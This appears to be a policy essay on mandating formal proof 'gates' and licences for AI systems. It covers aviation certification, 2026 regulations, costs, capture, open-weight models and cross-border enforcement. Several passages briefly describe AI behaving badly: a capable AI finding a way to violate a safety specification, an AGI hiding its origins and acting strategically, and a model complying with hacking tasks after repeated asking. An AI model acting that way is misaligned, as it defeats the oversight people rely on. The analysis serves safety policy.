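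The NCSC recommends running agents in isolated environments (sandboxing), with human oversight and tight access control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* adds monitoring and the ability to halt an agent rapidly. Biometric Update also lists short-lived credentials, tamper-proof logs and a default ban on network access. The ban resembles a gate because it applies before the agent acts, while a halt comes only after someone notices a problem. This advice is voluntary too, and the NCSC intends to replace it with formal guidance.

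### Formal proof in aircraft software

Aviation authorities have already decided how to treat a proof about software. Before an airliner can carry passengers, an authority must certify it, and the manufacturer must show that its software is fit for purpose. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have a minor effect. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts the standard as one way to comply with its rules, but not the only way.

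A supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allows a manufacturer to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The manufacturer must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when the property might be false. The manufacturer must also state its assumptions and explain why they are reasonable. Some tests on the real hardware remain necessary because the processor may not behave as the engineers assumed.

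Authorities therefore give credit for proof without requiring it. A manufacturer can use proof where it costs less than testing, and tests elsewhere. Airbus did this on the A380 even before DO-333 existed, replacing unit tests with proofs for some of the aircraft's software. An AI regulator could likewise accept a valid certificate in place of part of a test programme. Gating would then save developers money on compliance, and those who couldn't produce a proof would still have another route to market.

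Current aviation rules would suit some parts of a gated AI system better than others. Under DO-178C, engineers are expected to trace each part of the code to a requirement, which is hard to do with the millions of numbers inside a neural network. The gatekeeper's short, human-written checker is much closer to the software these rules were written for. An authority might certify the checker and a conventional backup controller, and rely on them to contain the AI. It would still have to decide whether to trust the world model, so the manufacturer's justification of the model's assumptions would become a large part of the case for certification.

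### How close the law is to requiring a gate

| Rule or advice | Applies to | What someone checks | When | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety plan and incident reporting | From January 2027 | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models, mainly large ones | Compliance with the safety plan and other duties | Every year from January 2028 | Independent auditor | $1 million, then $3 million |
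| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Expertise and independence | Criteria under SB 813 due by January 2028 | State authorities | None for a developer that skips an audit |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls | After signing in September 2026 | Outside auditor and board committee | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and users of the systems | Risk management, testing and human oversight | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
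| Joint guidance on agents | Organisations that build or run agents | Identity and permission | Before each action | Policy decision point | None |
| NCSC interim advice | Organisations that build or run agents | Access, isolation and behaviour | Before and during operation | The organisation | None |
| DO-178C and DO-333 | Makers of aircraft software | Development and testing, or proof | Before certification | The maker and an aviation authority | Refusal of a certificate |

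No rule in this table requires formal proof that an AI system's action is safe before the system takes it. The table doesn't cover every country or contract, and a defence ministry or railway authority could require such proof for a particular machine. But the general AI laws of the European Union and these three American states let developers run an ungated system if they meet the laws' other duties.

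The parts of a mandate already exist, but under separate regimes. The EU can keep a high-risk system off the market if it doesn't comply, but it accepts tests as evidence and often lets the provider judge them. The cybersecurity agencies recommend a checkpoint where software can block any action, but they can't require it, and the check they recommend doesn't need a world model. Aviation authorities know how to evaluate a proof, but they do so for software whose behaviour engineers have specified in detail.

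Official activity in the autumn of 2026 did little to bring these pieces together. On 12 October, the British government announced that it was examining stronger legal protections and preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). The announcement imposed no new duty on developers. The UK's AI Security Institute was also evaluating the latest models, but the government didn't make their release depend on the results.

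Standards bodies are working on the more basic problem of identifying AI agents and proving their authority to act. In July the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, launched a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. Biometric Update reports that 54 governments and 48 companies support it. The group is developing a way to prove that a person or business has legally authorised an agent to act for them. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the study group responsible, said in November that agents already act without a verifiable identity or proof of authority. A regulator would need reliable identities to enforce a gate, since it would have to know whose agent had bypassed it.

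## How a universal gate requirement would work as a licence

If the law forbade anyone to run an AI system without a proof certificate, the certificate would become part of a licence. An authority would have to approve the safety specification and world model used in the proof, because a firm free to choose its own could prove something trivial about an unrealistic world and then be allowed to run its system. That approval would matter far more than the program that checks the proof.

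### One firm's route to permission

Ammann lists healthcare delivery and triage among the possible applications of ARIA's tools. Suppose a small British firm sells AI that schedules operations, beds and staff for hospitals, and Parliament makes gates compulsory for every AI system.

The firm first chooses a specification from the health regulator's approved list. One clause requires the chance of running out of beds for emergency patients to be at most 2 per cent on any night. The firm can choose between a specification for children's hospitals and one for general hospitals, but it can't change the 2 per cent limit. The regulator chose that limit, which can't be derived mathematically because it depends on how to divide beds between emergency patients and people waiting for operations such as hip replacements.

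The firm then submits its world model, which describes how many emergency patients arrive, how long operations last and how often staff fall ill. Suppose emergency admissions follow a Poisson distribution, the usual description of independent random arrivals, with an average of 20 a night. If the scheduler always keeps 30 beds free, the chance of running out is 1.3 per cent and it passes. But an assessor might insist on an average of 22, based on the last two winters. The chance is then 4.1 per cent, and the scheduler fails unless it keeps 32 beds free. Both calculations are correct, so the result depends on which average the assessor accepts. Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit world models because the proof assumes that the model correctly describes what might happen.

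The firm can choose how to obtain the certificate. It can use any AI system to search for a proof, and it can hold a few extra beds if that makes the proof easier to find. The regulator has no reason to interfere with these commercial decisions.

The checker then accepts or rejects the certificate. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a 300-line Python program that checks proofs in MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics. A firm can't negotiate the result, and a hostile official can't make the program reject a valid proof. People still have to decide which version of the checker counts and confirm that the certificate belongs to the software the hospital has installed. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, can help with the second task.

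After launch, the firm has to report changes, and it is usually the first to know about them. Suppose a hospital opens a new ward in the same week that the firm installs a newer AI model. If the gate checks each action, the new AI model doesn't affect the proof, but the new ward makes the world model out of date. The firm has a reason to call the ward a minor change, because a review costs money. The regulator can limit this by listing the changes that need a review and by making every certificate expire after a few months. It can also collect admissions data. If the world model assumes 20 admissions a night and the true average is 22, thirty nights of records will typically show an average nearly two and a half standard errors above 20, which is enough to justify a review.

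The regulator may withdraw clearance after an incident, a false report or a missed renewal. The software could stop automatically, but staff might then have to draw up timetables by hand during a flu outbreak. The hospital therefore needs an approved fallback, and an official needs discretion over how long it may keep using the old system. That discretion will probably favour large suppliers, because suspending a firm that serves two hundred hospitals could cause a national emergency.

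An American agency would also have to defend its decisions in court. Mark and Scher (2025) find in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give a model's algorithms or outputs some protection as free speech but doesn't rule out regulation. A licensing scheme would also have to satisfy administrative law, which limits what an agency may do without authority from Congress.

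### Which proposals ask for proof

Several researchers have proposed licences for AI, but Tegmark and Omohundro are among the few who want the licence to depend on a mathematical proof. They compare their scheme to the approval of medicines, where a company has to satisfy experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a drug. A developer would have to prove that a potentially harmful AI system met standards society had agreed on. The law would require powerful hardware to block any code that lacked a proof, which would make enforcement automatic. AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them find omissions.

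An important difference from medicines is that FDA experts can look at clinical trial results and refuse a drug because of a problem nobody foresaw. If hardware enforces the rule automatically, people have to put all of that judgement into the specification beforehand. Tegmark and Omohundro partly allow for this with "provable meta-contracts", which are formal rules for changing other rules, such as a voting procedure. A vote can correct a specification, but only after someone notices what is wrong with it.

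Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that society should rely only on systems with a proof of safety. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists, there must be some way to violate the safety requirement, and a powerful AI system might find it. But a firm can fail to find a proof in time even when one exists, so a licence that requires a proof will keep some safe products off the market.

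Omohundro has since applied the idea to liability. Windfall Trust's *Regulating AGI* sets out his case that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will be able to hide where it came from and act strategically, which would make lawsuits after the event ineffective. He wants "provable contracts" to check an action before it happens. This is a reason to prefer a licence to liability for very capable AI systems. It applies less to a hospital's scheduler, because the hospital can easily identify the firm that supplied it.

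Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, asks for something slightly weaker than proof. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building controllable tools instead. According to the essay's website, autonomous systems need guarantees that limit their scope of action. A guarantee consists of a probability and "a reason to believe that number". A formal proof would qualify, but so might a long record of tests, since Aguirre wants the kind of figures that other safety-critical fields already use. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, recommends sorting AI systems into tiers of risk, with stricter standards for riskier tiers, much as American law sorts drugs into five classes.

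*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposes a licence that doesn't require formal proof. Developers would need one to deploy a frontier model widely. They might also need one to develop a model, because thieves could steal it or staff could use it internally before its release. A development licence might require the developer to protect the model from theft and assess the risks before training begins. This is based on the American system for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights. The paper reserves licences for the most dangerous AI activities, where other rules seem inadequate, and says that licensing the systems of 2023 might be excessive. The licence would therefore probably not cover the hospital scheduler.

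Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose licensing the regulators instead. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed private firm. That firm could write rules, inspect data or build monitoring software, and the government could suspend or revoke its licence if it didn't achieve the outcome. Officials would then supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will attract investment in better ways of checking AI. A private regulator could choose to require formal proofs, but the scheme doesn't depend on them. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a market would regulate.

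*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their idea by proposing competing private bodies that would hold frontier developers to a higher standard of care. California's SB 813 also relies on private verification bodies but leaves their audits voluntary.

Licensing had powerful supporters in 2023. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), Sam Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI supported risk assessments before deployment as part of "licensing requirements". Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, also asked the Senate for a licensing regime, and two senators proposed one that would include audits. The federal government has since moved away from licensing. The Hoover Institution reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators, and stated that nothing in it should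 be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

### How established companies could shape the rules

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examine whether governments could carry out proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. A summary, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing may be technically or institutionally infeasible, because it needs a dedicated agency and clear criteria that could take years to establish. Licensing could also reduce public safety by burdening researchers and firms with few resources, leaving the market to a handful of rich companies. Guha and colleagues think many of these problems would also affect disclosure, registration and auditing.

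A gate-based licence would avoid some of the vagueness, because a firm either has a valid certificate or doesn't. But the agency would still need staff who can judge a model of hospital admissions, and those staff may have to rely on the industry for information. A company that supplies two hundred hospitals has more data on admissions than anyone else. If its data support an average of 20 patients a night, a regulator with no data of its own will find it hard to insist on 22.

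This imbalance has a precedent in accounting. Hadfield and Clark cite research showing that industry groups supplied 60 to 65 per cent of the responses to drafts from the American board that sets accounting standards. Large companies can afford to take part in setting standards, but a patients' group may not have anyone who can read a world model.

Supporters of licensing recognise the danger of regulatory capture. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. Anderljung and colleagues suggest involving many interest groups, relying on independent experts, rotating officials and making them wait before they take jobs in the industry. Formal methods allow a further remedy, which is to make the regulator publish each model's assumptions. A rival or a journalist could then see that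 it accepted a value of 20 instead of 22 and ask why. Favouritism is harder to detect when an inspector decides from a general impression of the product.

### What a licence would cost a small firm

No regulator appears to have published the cost of licensing formally gated AI, so this example uses assumed figures. Suppose a firm spends £1 million to build a world model, get it accepted and obtain the first certificate, and spreads this over five years. It spends another £300,000 a year on staff and fees to keep the certificate valid. The fixed cost is £500,000 a year for each product, and running the checks costs another 0.1 per cent of revenue. For comparison, the SEC thought a broker would need about $300,000 to build its order checks from scratch, but a model of a hospital is probably harder to build.

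| | Revenue of £10m | Revenue of £10bn |
|---|---|---|
| Products that need a certificate | 1 | 20 |
| Fixed cost per year | £500,000 | £10m |
| Running the checks | £10,000 | £10m |
| Total | £510,000 | £20m |
| Share of revenue | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of profit, if profit is 10% of revenue | 51% | 2% |

The small firm loses about half its profit and the large one loses a fiftieth, even though the large firm needs twenty certificates. The small firm could raise its prices, but hospitals might then buy from the large one.

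Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies for smaller organisations. In the example, the government would have to pay 98 per cent of the small firm's fixed cost to bring its burden down to 0.2 per cent of revenue. An openly available world model of a typical hospital, which any firm could adapt, might be cheaper for the taxpayer. If it cut every firm's fixed cost by four-fifths, the small firm would spend 1.1 per cent of its revenue on the licence and the large firm 0.12 per cent. The small firm's burden would still be about nine times as heavy, but the firm could probably stay in business.

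Exempting small firms would be simpler, but each hospital faces the same danger whoever supplies its software. An exemption for research is easier to defend. A university group that tests a scheduler on old records can't leave an emergency patient without a bed, so it could work without a certificate until it wanted the scheduler to control beds in a real hospital. This would address much of the concern about safety research, if the licence covered only deployment.

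### The same mistake in every hospital

Suppose the approved specification limits shortages of emergency beds but doesn't mention cancelled operations. A scheduler could then cancel hip replacements all winter and keep its certificate. The grid specification that let a controller cut off whole towns had the same kind of gap, and Lahiri's empty-list example is evidence that expert reviewers can miss such gaps.

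A licence would spread the omission to every hospital. If 100 hospitals each write their own specification and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious gap, about one hospital will have a gap, and its neighbours can take some of its patients. If all 100 use the same specification, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all have the gap. The average number of affected hospitals is the same, but when every hospital is affected, patients have nowhere else to go. Capable AI makes this worse, because a system that searches hard for efficient timetables is likely to find the gap wherever it runs.

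On the other hand, far more people will examine a national specification than a single hospital's, and one correction will fix it everywhere. If the extra scrutiny reduced the chance of a gap to 0.1 per cent, the expected number of affected hospitals would fall from one to 0.1. The regulator could also try each new specification in a few hospitals before requiring it in the rest.

A regulator could routinely check for some predictable gaps in a specification. For example, a system can meet a limit on one kind of harm by refusing to do useful work, so the specification also needs a limit on refusals. China's technical standard for generative AI has both. According to Hadfield and Clark, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those that it should answer. These are tests on samples rather than proofs, but a hospital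 specification could similarly limit both bed shortages and cancelled operations.

Competing private regulators would provide some variety, since each could use a different world model. But they would all work towards the outcome the government requires, so an omission from that outcome would affect all their clients.

### Certifiers who compete for customers

Firms that can choose their certifier will prefer one that is cheap, quick and perhaps lenient. Hadfield and Clark anticipated this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of their article. They argued that private regulators wouldn't compete on the quality of their regulation, because each could keep its licence only by demonstrating that it achieved the outcomes the government required.

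That answer depends on whether the government can measure the outcome. If the risk of having too few emergency beds is limited to 2 per cent a night, a shortage should occur on about seven nights a year, so a scheduler that exceeded the limit several times over would be obvious within a year. Limits on rare disasters are much harder to supervise this way. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe per system in 100,000 years, and a lenient certifier has 100 clients who all run ten times that risk. There is still about a 90 per cent chance that none of them will cause a catastrophe in the next ten years, so the certifier's record will probably look perfect.

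The threat to revoke a certifier's licence also has to be believable. Suppose a certifier makes £1 million a year if it is strict and £1.4 million if it is lenient, and it discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year. Being strict is more profitable if leniency carries more than a 4 per cent chance each year of losing the licence for good. But a government may be unable to make even that threat believable if one certifier covers half the country's hospitals. Hadfield and Clark therefore suggest limiting certifiers' market shares, and they expect certifiers to watch each other for cheating. They concede that competition between certifiers may fail if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI, since there would be too little business to support several certifiers.

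The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-documented failure of delegation. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Hadfield and Clark describe the FAA's supervision as grossly underfunded and inadequate, and note that government inspectors had reported this repeatedly before the crashes. They argue that private regulators should be independent of the companies they regulate, and that the government must pay for enough supervision of its own.

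The Boeing case is strong evidence about poor supervision but weaker about competition, because Boeing wasn't choosing among rival certifiers. Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are a closer parallel. They sold ratings to the firms whose securities they rated. According to Hadfield and Clark, the law shielded them from liability for errors, and no government body formally supervised them.

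A formal gate would prevent one kind of leniency, since anyone can rerun the checker and expose a certifier that accepted an invalid proof. It wouldn't stop a certifier from accepting an unrealistic world model. On the 737 MAX, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. A safety proof that assumed the sensor worked could have been valid, and the aircraft would have been just as dangerous. The regulator could approve world models itself and leave only the proofs to private certifiers, but it would then need the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

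### What open checking can settle

Dalrymple wanted the modelling language and checking tools to be open source, with no patents unless their owners promised not to use them aggressively. He feared that a patchwork of proprietary rights would make it harder for many parties to check each other's certificates. The machine-learning branch, however, was to work in secret, because its methods could also help people misuse AI.

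With open tools, a hospital could check the scheduling firm's certificate itself instead of trusting the firm, its certifier or the regulator. A small firm wouldn't have to pay a larger rival for permission to use the official format. A second hospital could reuse most of the evidence if its wards and patients were similar enough to those in the model. Ammann wants organisations to share proofs in this way, so that one team can build on another's verified component and a regulator can accept a supplier's evidence.

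The firm may not be able to publish everything, because its scheduler may be a trade secret and the hospital's records contain confidential information about patients. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the secret scheduler meets the public specification. But if the firm also hides the world model, outsiders can confirm that the proof is valid without learning that it assumes 20 emergency patients a night. A regulator that allowed secret schedulers should therefore still make firms publish their models' assumptions, with personal details removed.

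Open checking also doesn't settle whether the 2 per cent limit is right, because people can agree that a scheduler meets it and still disagree about whether patients should bear that risk. Hadfield and Clark make a similar point about technical standards for bias in AI, which offer statistical measures for a question that courts and regulators normally decide through law. They want elected governments to set the outcomes, since engineers have no special authority to choose between groups of patients.

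ARIA has funded research on how to make such choices. Its teams were to develop ways for people with different interests to deliberate about acceptable risks, and bargaining formulas for combining their preferences. Ammann hopes for specifications close to what the affected public "would endorse on reflection". In the hospital example, emergency patients, people waiting for operations and nurses might each accept a different limit, and a formula could produce a compromise. But somebody has to decide whom to invite and how much weight each group gets, so whoever designs the procedure takes over some of the regulator's discretion. Ammann also asks how people could contest decisions after institutions come to rely on these tools. For the hospital, that would mean giving patients a way to challenge the specification.

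### One sector or every sector

A health regulator could require gates only for hospital software, or Parliament could require them for all AI. The choice affects each of the objections.

| Issue | Mandate for one sector | General mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the specification | A regulator that knows the field can be precise | A central body must be vague or write many specifications |
| Capture | The sector's main suppliers have the most influence | The largest AI developers have the most influence |
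| Fixed costs | Fall only on firms in the sector, but a firm in three sectors may need three licences | Fall on low-risk firms too, though all can share tools |
| Flawed specification | Affects one sector | May affect every sector that uses the same clause |
| Private certifiers | May be too few to compete | Have more customers, but the government must judge their work in many fields |
| Open checking | Formats may differ between regulators | One format and one checker can serve everyone |

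The sector mandate works better where judgement matters most, because people who understand hospitals can argue about whether 20 or 22 is the right figure. A central AI agency would have to settle such figures for electricity, banking and farming as well. The sector mandate also spares firms whose products can do little harm. A bakery that uses AI to order flour would gain almost nothing from a gate, and a fixed cost of £500,000 a year would put it out of business.

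A government can establish a common format, which is the main advantage of a general mandate, without imposing the mandate. It could maintain one open checker and one public register of certificates, and let each sector's regulator approve the specifications and world models. A firm working in three sectors would still need three approvals, but it would only have to learn one proof language.

Sector regulators would struggle with general-purpose AI. The same agent might schedule a hospital's operations, buy its medicines and rewrite its software, with a different authority responsible for each task, or none. The developer of the underlying model might not belong to any regulated sector. A general mandate could in principle cover these cases, but only if someone could specify what the model must never do in any setting, and nobody has yet done so. For frontier models, a licence based on tests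 and security, like the one Anderljung and colleagues propose, is therefore easier to put into practice than one based on proof.

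## What happens when some countries require gates and others do not

A government can enforce a licence requirement only against people it can reach. If Britain made gates compulsory and its trading partners didn't, British firms would pay for proofs while ungated AI, or things made with it, still arrived from abroad. However, a country with a large enough market can sometimes get foreign firms to adopt its standard everywhere.

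### Four ways round a national mandate

The simplest way to avoid a mandate is to move the computers to a country without one. A company that uses AI to design molecules could do this and send the results home. Moving wouldn't work for a grid controller, because it has to send instructions to British power stations, and Ofgem could forbid NESO to accept them from any system without a certificate. A mandate is therefore harder to avoid if it covers the use of AI in Britain as well as the computers there.

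Customers can also stay where they are and buy ungated AI from abroad over the internet. A regulator can fine a foreign supplier that has British staff or bank accounts, but it has little power over one that has neither. It could punish the customer instead. That would probably work for hospitals and banks, which keep records and have licences to lose, but not for thousands of individuals and small firms.

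Imports are harder to police because the AI never enters the country. Suppose a foreign company lets ungated agents write accounting software, while its British rival waits for a gatekeeper to approve each action its agents take. The finished programs may be identical. Britain could require a proof about the program itself, and the foreign company could supply one no matter which AI wrote the code. That would protect British users from a faulty program, but it wouldn't protect people whose servers the agents broke into while writing it.

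The European Union has a similar problem with carbon, and since January 2026 it has charged for the emissions from making imported steel, cement and some other goods. A charge on ungated AI would be harder to calculate. Inspectors can estimate emissions from a factory's fuel and equipment, but a program contains no record of how many unchecked decisions went into it.

The fourth route is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that anyone can download, run and change it. A law-abiding hospital can put such a model behind a gate, but someone who wants to break the law can run it without one, and a regulator may have no supplier it can order to stop providing it.

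### How soon a gated capability appears without a gate

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

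That test favours open models, because they count as having caught up if they outscore the closed model in as few as 5 per cent of statistical resamples. If an open model's estimated score has to exceed the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. The true gap may be wider still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best systems.

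Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer figures for particular skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an earlier estimate.

| Published | What the researchers measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | General capability since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
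| July 2026, AISI | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026, Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

The two hacking estimates come from different tests, so we can't conclude from them that the gap widened over the summer. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

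Even the longer estimates leave little time for certification. If a developer needs six months to certify a new model, as in the earlier example, then by the May average an ungated open model of similar ability would appear two months before the gated product. By the October figure for hacking, the two would appear at about the same time.

The developer of an open model can't force users to keep its safeguards. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task but complied after testers asked a few more times. Open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

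Banning open models would also take them away from defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

Many users of the largest open models still need a data centre, which gives governments some control, though not for long. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards catch up with a given level of frontier performance within a year or less. After that, enforcing a gate on that level of capability could mean inspecting home computers.

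### When a large market sets the standard

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the opposing force the Brussels effect in 2012. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and following them everywhere may be cheaper than maintaining two versions of its product. This is most likely when the market is too big to abandon, the regulator can enforce its rules, and separate regional versions are expensive to make.

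Companies have extended some of the EU's digital rules to customers elsewhere, but not others. When its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights to consumers worldwide. Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent, which took those users out of the law's reach. Apple began selling iPhones with USB-C sockets worldwide in 2023, a year before the EU required them. But when the EU made Apple allow rival app stores in 2024, Apple didn't extend the change to the United States. Apple can switch a software feature on or off by country, but making iPhones with two types of socket would complicate manufacturing.

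A gate on each action resembles the app store, because a developer could switch it off outside the countries that require it. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a ten-second action, a firm's AI would do £100 million worth of work a year abroad without the gate, and the firm bears a tenth of the harm. Keeping the gate on abroad would cost the firm about £6.6 million a year, so it would run a second, ungated version unless that cost more. If the gate instead used fixed rules that added only 1.9 per cent to running time and rejected nothing useful, keeping it on would cost about £0.9 million a year, and the firm might not bother with a second version.

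Gating should spread more easily to countries that do not require it when one proof covers a controller's whole policy. Once a developer has trained a controller and proved that it meets the specification, making an ungated version may require a second round of training. The developer might prefer to sell the verified controller everywhere, even if it is slightly less profitable in some countries.

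The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and foreign providers and users if the system's output is used there. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A safety assessment of a model is as valid in Texas as in France, so rules that require one can easily affect what a company does everywhere.

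It is too early to tell whether the Act's stricter requirements for high-risk systems will spread, because legislators have postponed them to December 2027 or later. The postponement is some evidence against the Brussels effect. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, when the technical standards weren't ready and many companies were complaining that the rules would make Europe less competitive. Foreign competition can therefore weaken a rule before firms elsewhere have had reason to copy it.

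A company can also stay out of the strict market. In 2024 Meta kept models that could interpret images out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A gate that cost much more than complying with the EU's rules would give companies a stronger reason to do the same, particularly if the country requiring it had a smaller market than the EU.

### Whether safety rules would lose America its race with China

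Opponents of a mandate often argue that it would let another country take the lead. The blogger Scott Alexander (2025) replies in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the safety laws under discussion would add only 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model.

His estimate starts with two non-profit organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, whose annual budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work, compared with at least $25 billion to train a model such as GPT-6. That is 0.1 per cent of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would make the real cost about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He adds perhaps another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location.

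Alexander thought the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. Raising US training costs by 2 per cent would reduce the ratio from 10 to about 9.8. If computing power grows at a steady rate, that would shorten the lead by three to six days.

He considers chip exports much more important. He cites projections that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling China advanced chips openly could reduce that to about twice as much.

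Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, agrees with most of these points but not the conclusion. He argues that a company can't separate safety work from its other work, so the extra coordination slows the whole organisation. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in the legal department. He thinks they slow the business by far more than 2.5 per cent. He also expects rules to accumulate, and thinks they could discourage talented young engineers from joining.

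Alexander's estimate already accounts for part of this objection, since most of his first 1 per cent is an allowance for complexity, staffing and delay. But he bases that allowance on informal conversations, and Krishnan doesn't measure how much speed Facebook loses either. They also disagree about what the race will be like. Krishnan argues that if AI can rapidly improve itself and the two countries are nearly level, even a modest delay could be disastrous.

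Neither of them estimates the cost of formally checking every action. Alexander considers laws that make a few large companies publish safety policies, test their models and report dangerous results. A company pays most of the cost of complying with such laws once per model, not for every action.

Alexander's reasoning may count against a universal gate. He thinks China's best chance is to deploy AI faster in factories, infrastructure and weapons, and he criticises a Colorado law that makes schools, hospitals and businesses assess their AI for discrimination every year. A gate on every AI system would burden the same users, probably more heavily. His argument fits better with a gate limited to a few dangerous uses.

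Certification could also delay developers much longer than the rules he considered. If a developer with a lead of one to two years had to wait six months before using a new model, it would lose between a quarter and a half of that lead. The loss would be smaller if the developer could use the model for research in the meantime, or if China imposed a similar delay.

### Enforcement that could reach across borders

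Cloud companies are an obvious place to enforce a mandate, because they rent computers to customers in many countries. A government could forbid them to host an AI system unless all its actions passed through an approved gatekeeper. Processors already on sale offer remote attestation, which produces a signed report of the software they have loaded. A cloud company could use this report to confirm that the gatekeeper was running, but it would also have to prevent the AI from sending instructions by another route.

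Rules for cloud companies have started with the simpler step of identifying customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal didn't require a gate. Even a stricter rule wouldn't cover companies that own their computers, and customers could move to a provider in a country without the rule.

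A chip that ran only approved workloads would be harder to avoid. Phones and game consoles already block software without a valid digital signature, so the basic mechanism works. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending it to powerful AI chips, which would require a proof before running software, but no chipmaker appears to sell such a chip. The safeguard would also depend on whoever approved the software, because the arithmetic for balancing a power grid looks much like the arithmetic for planning an attack on it.

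Nvidia's attempt to limit one use of its chips shows how such limits can fail. In 2021 it released graphics cards that halved their speed when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally published software that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 miners had found a way to restore full speed on most of the others. An AI chip could have better protection, but a government or a large company would have more money than the miners to spend on defeating it.

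Location checks are closer to use. Nvidia has developed optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in. Alexander points out that tracking would help stop smuggling and monitor any future international pause. But a location check can't establish whether the AI has a gate, and chips sold without such protection will remain in use for years. Export controls also become less effective as China learns to make its own chips, which Alexander expected to take until the 2030s.

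Mutual recognition among countries that require gates would save firms from certifying the same system repeatedly. A German regulator could rerun the proof for a British hospital's scheduling system and get the same answer, but it would still have to approve the world model and the limit on bed shortages for German patients.

About thirty governments already recognise each other's security certificates for computer products under a system called the Common Criteria. However, recognition generally stops at the second of seven levels of assurance, and only the seventh requires a formally verified design. Recognition also depends on trust in the other regulator. After the 737 MAX crashes, European authorities conducted their own review and kept the aircraft grounded for two months longer than the Americans did.

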